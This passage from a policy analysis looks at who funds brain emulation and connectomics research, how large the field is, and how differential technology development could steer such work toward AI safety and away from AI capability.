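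The same people often have several roles in this small field. Niccolò Zanichelli, who co-wrote both the 2024 roadmap and the 2025 report on brain emulation, is affiliated with the Amaranth Foundation. Patrick Mineault has published a survey of possible data-collection projects with the same foundation. Foresight helped to pay for the 2025 report, as did the company of Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote it. People who know the field well can choose projects quickly, but a funder should also get advice from people who don't stand to benefit.

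Private funding can be large, but it can also end suddenly. The Astera Institute has committed more than $1 billion over ten years to research, fellowships and investments. That is about $100 million a year, roughly half of what the BRAIN Initiative loses when the Cures Act payments stop, although Astera may spend it on quite different work. Nexus, a fund for research on autism, bipolar disorder and Parkinson's disease, invested more than $100 million within two years and then closed.

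Investors prefer technology they can sell. In 2026 alone, they put more than $700 million into 25 companies that make implanted brain-computer interfaces, according to Neurotech Futures. Eon Systems also depends on persuading people that its technology will work, which gives it a reason to announce results early. Publishing its methods and test results in full would help outsiders judge them.

### Programmes outside the United States

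The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds neurotechnology. It gave Forest Neurotech a grant in 2025 for clinical tests, and its portfolio includes three projects on interfaces that combine living cells with electronics. The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and left a shared platform for brain data and simulation. China's national brain project combines basic neuroscience with research on brain disorders and brain-inspired computing. These programmes mainly serve science, medicine and technology, so any benefit to AI safety would be a by-product.

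The most ambitious European proposal comes from Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Germany. Neurotech Futures summarises his plan to map a complete human brain within ten years for $10 billion to $20 billion. Technicians would cut a donated brain into about 50,000 blocks, and thousands of electron microscopes would image them in parallel over 5 to 10 years. Software would trace the neurons and delete the images soon afterwards, leaving a few dozen petabytes of wiring data. Nobody could then go back to the images to correct mistakes. The plan would need far more accurate software than PATHFINDER to keep human proofreading within that budget.

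### How many people and how much money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says that everyone focused specifically on emulation could fit in one workshop room.

These figures allow a rough estimate of annual spending on emulation for the sake of AI safety. If the field has 60 people, enough to fill a workshop room, and each researcher costs $200,000 a year including equipment, the total is $12 million. With 500 people, it would be $100 million. If safety motivates a quarter of the work, that share comes to between $3 million and $25 million a year. Even the higher figure is about 6% of the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget. The quarter and the $200,000 are guesses, and the estimate leaves out other approaches, such as interpretability research at AI companies.

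According to the same summary, the world has spent only about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years. That is hard to believe, because the BRAIN Initiative alone received more than this in both 2022 and 2023. The figure may be based on a very narrow definition of basic neuroscience.

The summary's list of possible projects is more useful, because it shows what a funder could do with different amounts:

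| Budget | Examples |
|---|---|
| From $100,000 | Workshops, surveys of missing data, benchmarks for brain models |
| From $1 million | An organisation that tracks progress; recordings to fill gaps for worms, flies and zebrafish |
| From $10 million | New FROs; a map of ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain; a comparison of 5 to 20 individual insects |
| From $100 million | An emulation of an insect's brain; the first mouse connectome |
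| From $1 billion | An emulation of a mouse; partial human connectomes |
| From $10 billion | An international coalition to emulate a human brain, in a decade or more |

None of the projects on the list is specifically about AI safety. A funder interested only in safety might stop funding projects near the third row, since the LessWrong analysis of emulation judged that $10 million might be worth spending but $1 billion would not. The cheapest projects also look like good value for other reasons. For instance, a benchmark that exposes inaccurate brain models could save a later funder from spending $100 million on one.

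### Differential technology development

Some brain research could make AI more capable as well as safer. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed a general policy for such cases, now often called differential technology development. Funders and governments would speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first.

If a dangerous kind of AI would arrive in ten years and a reliable safeguard in twelve, there would be two years without protection. A project that brought both forward by three years would leave the same gap. A project that brought the safeguard forward by three years but the danger by only one would close the gap, because both would arrive in year nine. Whether a project reduces the risk therefore depends on how much it helps safety relative to capability, and both effects are hard to predict for basic research.

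Mineault and colleagues apply this idea by favouring work that improves safety without greatly increasing capability. The public programmes have few ways to do the same. The goal of the NSF workshop's agenda is better capabilities, and the BRAIN Initiative's ethical commitments concern how researchers treat people and their data. Neither includes a test for whether a discovery would help dangerous AI more than safety.

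Marblestone and Payne's milestones come closest, because they include labelling reward circuits and inviting safety researchers to study them. But a team could meet every milestone without making any AI system safer. A funder could make the money for the last three species depend on evidence from the first mouse. For example, researchers might have to show that a reward based on the mouse's circuits made simulated agents behave better in unfamiliar situations than a hand-designed reward did. The BRAIN Initiative could similarly add robustness tests to the benchmarks it plans for NeuroAI.

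Publication rules are harder to use. A project could release its map of the hypothalamus and brainstem immediately and hold back its map of the cortex, which may reveal more about how to build capable AI. Withholding the cortex map would make mistakes in it harder to find and would conflict with the openness that justifies public funding. It would also achieve little if another laboratory published a similar map.

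Choosing what to study is more promising, because nobody can leak data that a project never collected. For a brain map, this means starting with the reward circuits, which Marblestone and Payne would label only in the third year. For research on fine-tuning, it means funding experiments that measure honesty and caution.

Holding back brain research would probably do little to slow AI. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, nearly all of it on methods that don't depend on new neuroscience. Safety funders with a few million dollars can therefore achieve more by paying for safety experiments nobody else would run than by trying to restrict what others publish. The exception would be a major discovery about how the cortex learns, and none of these programmes has announced a plan for handling one.
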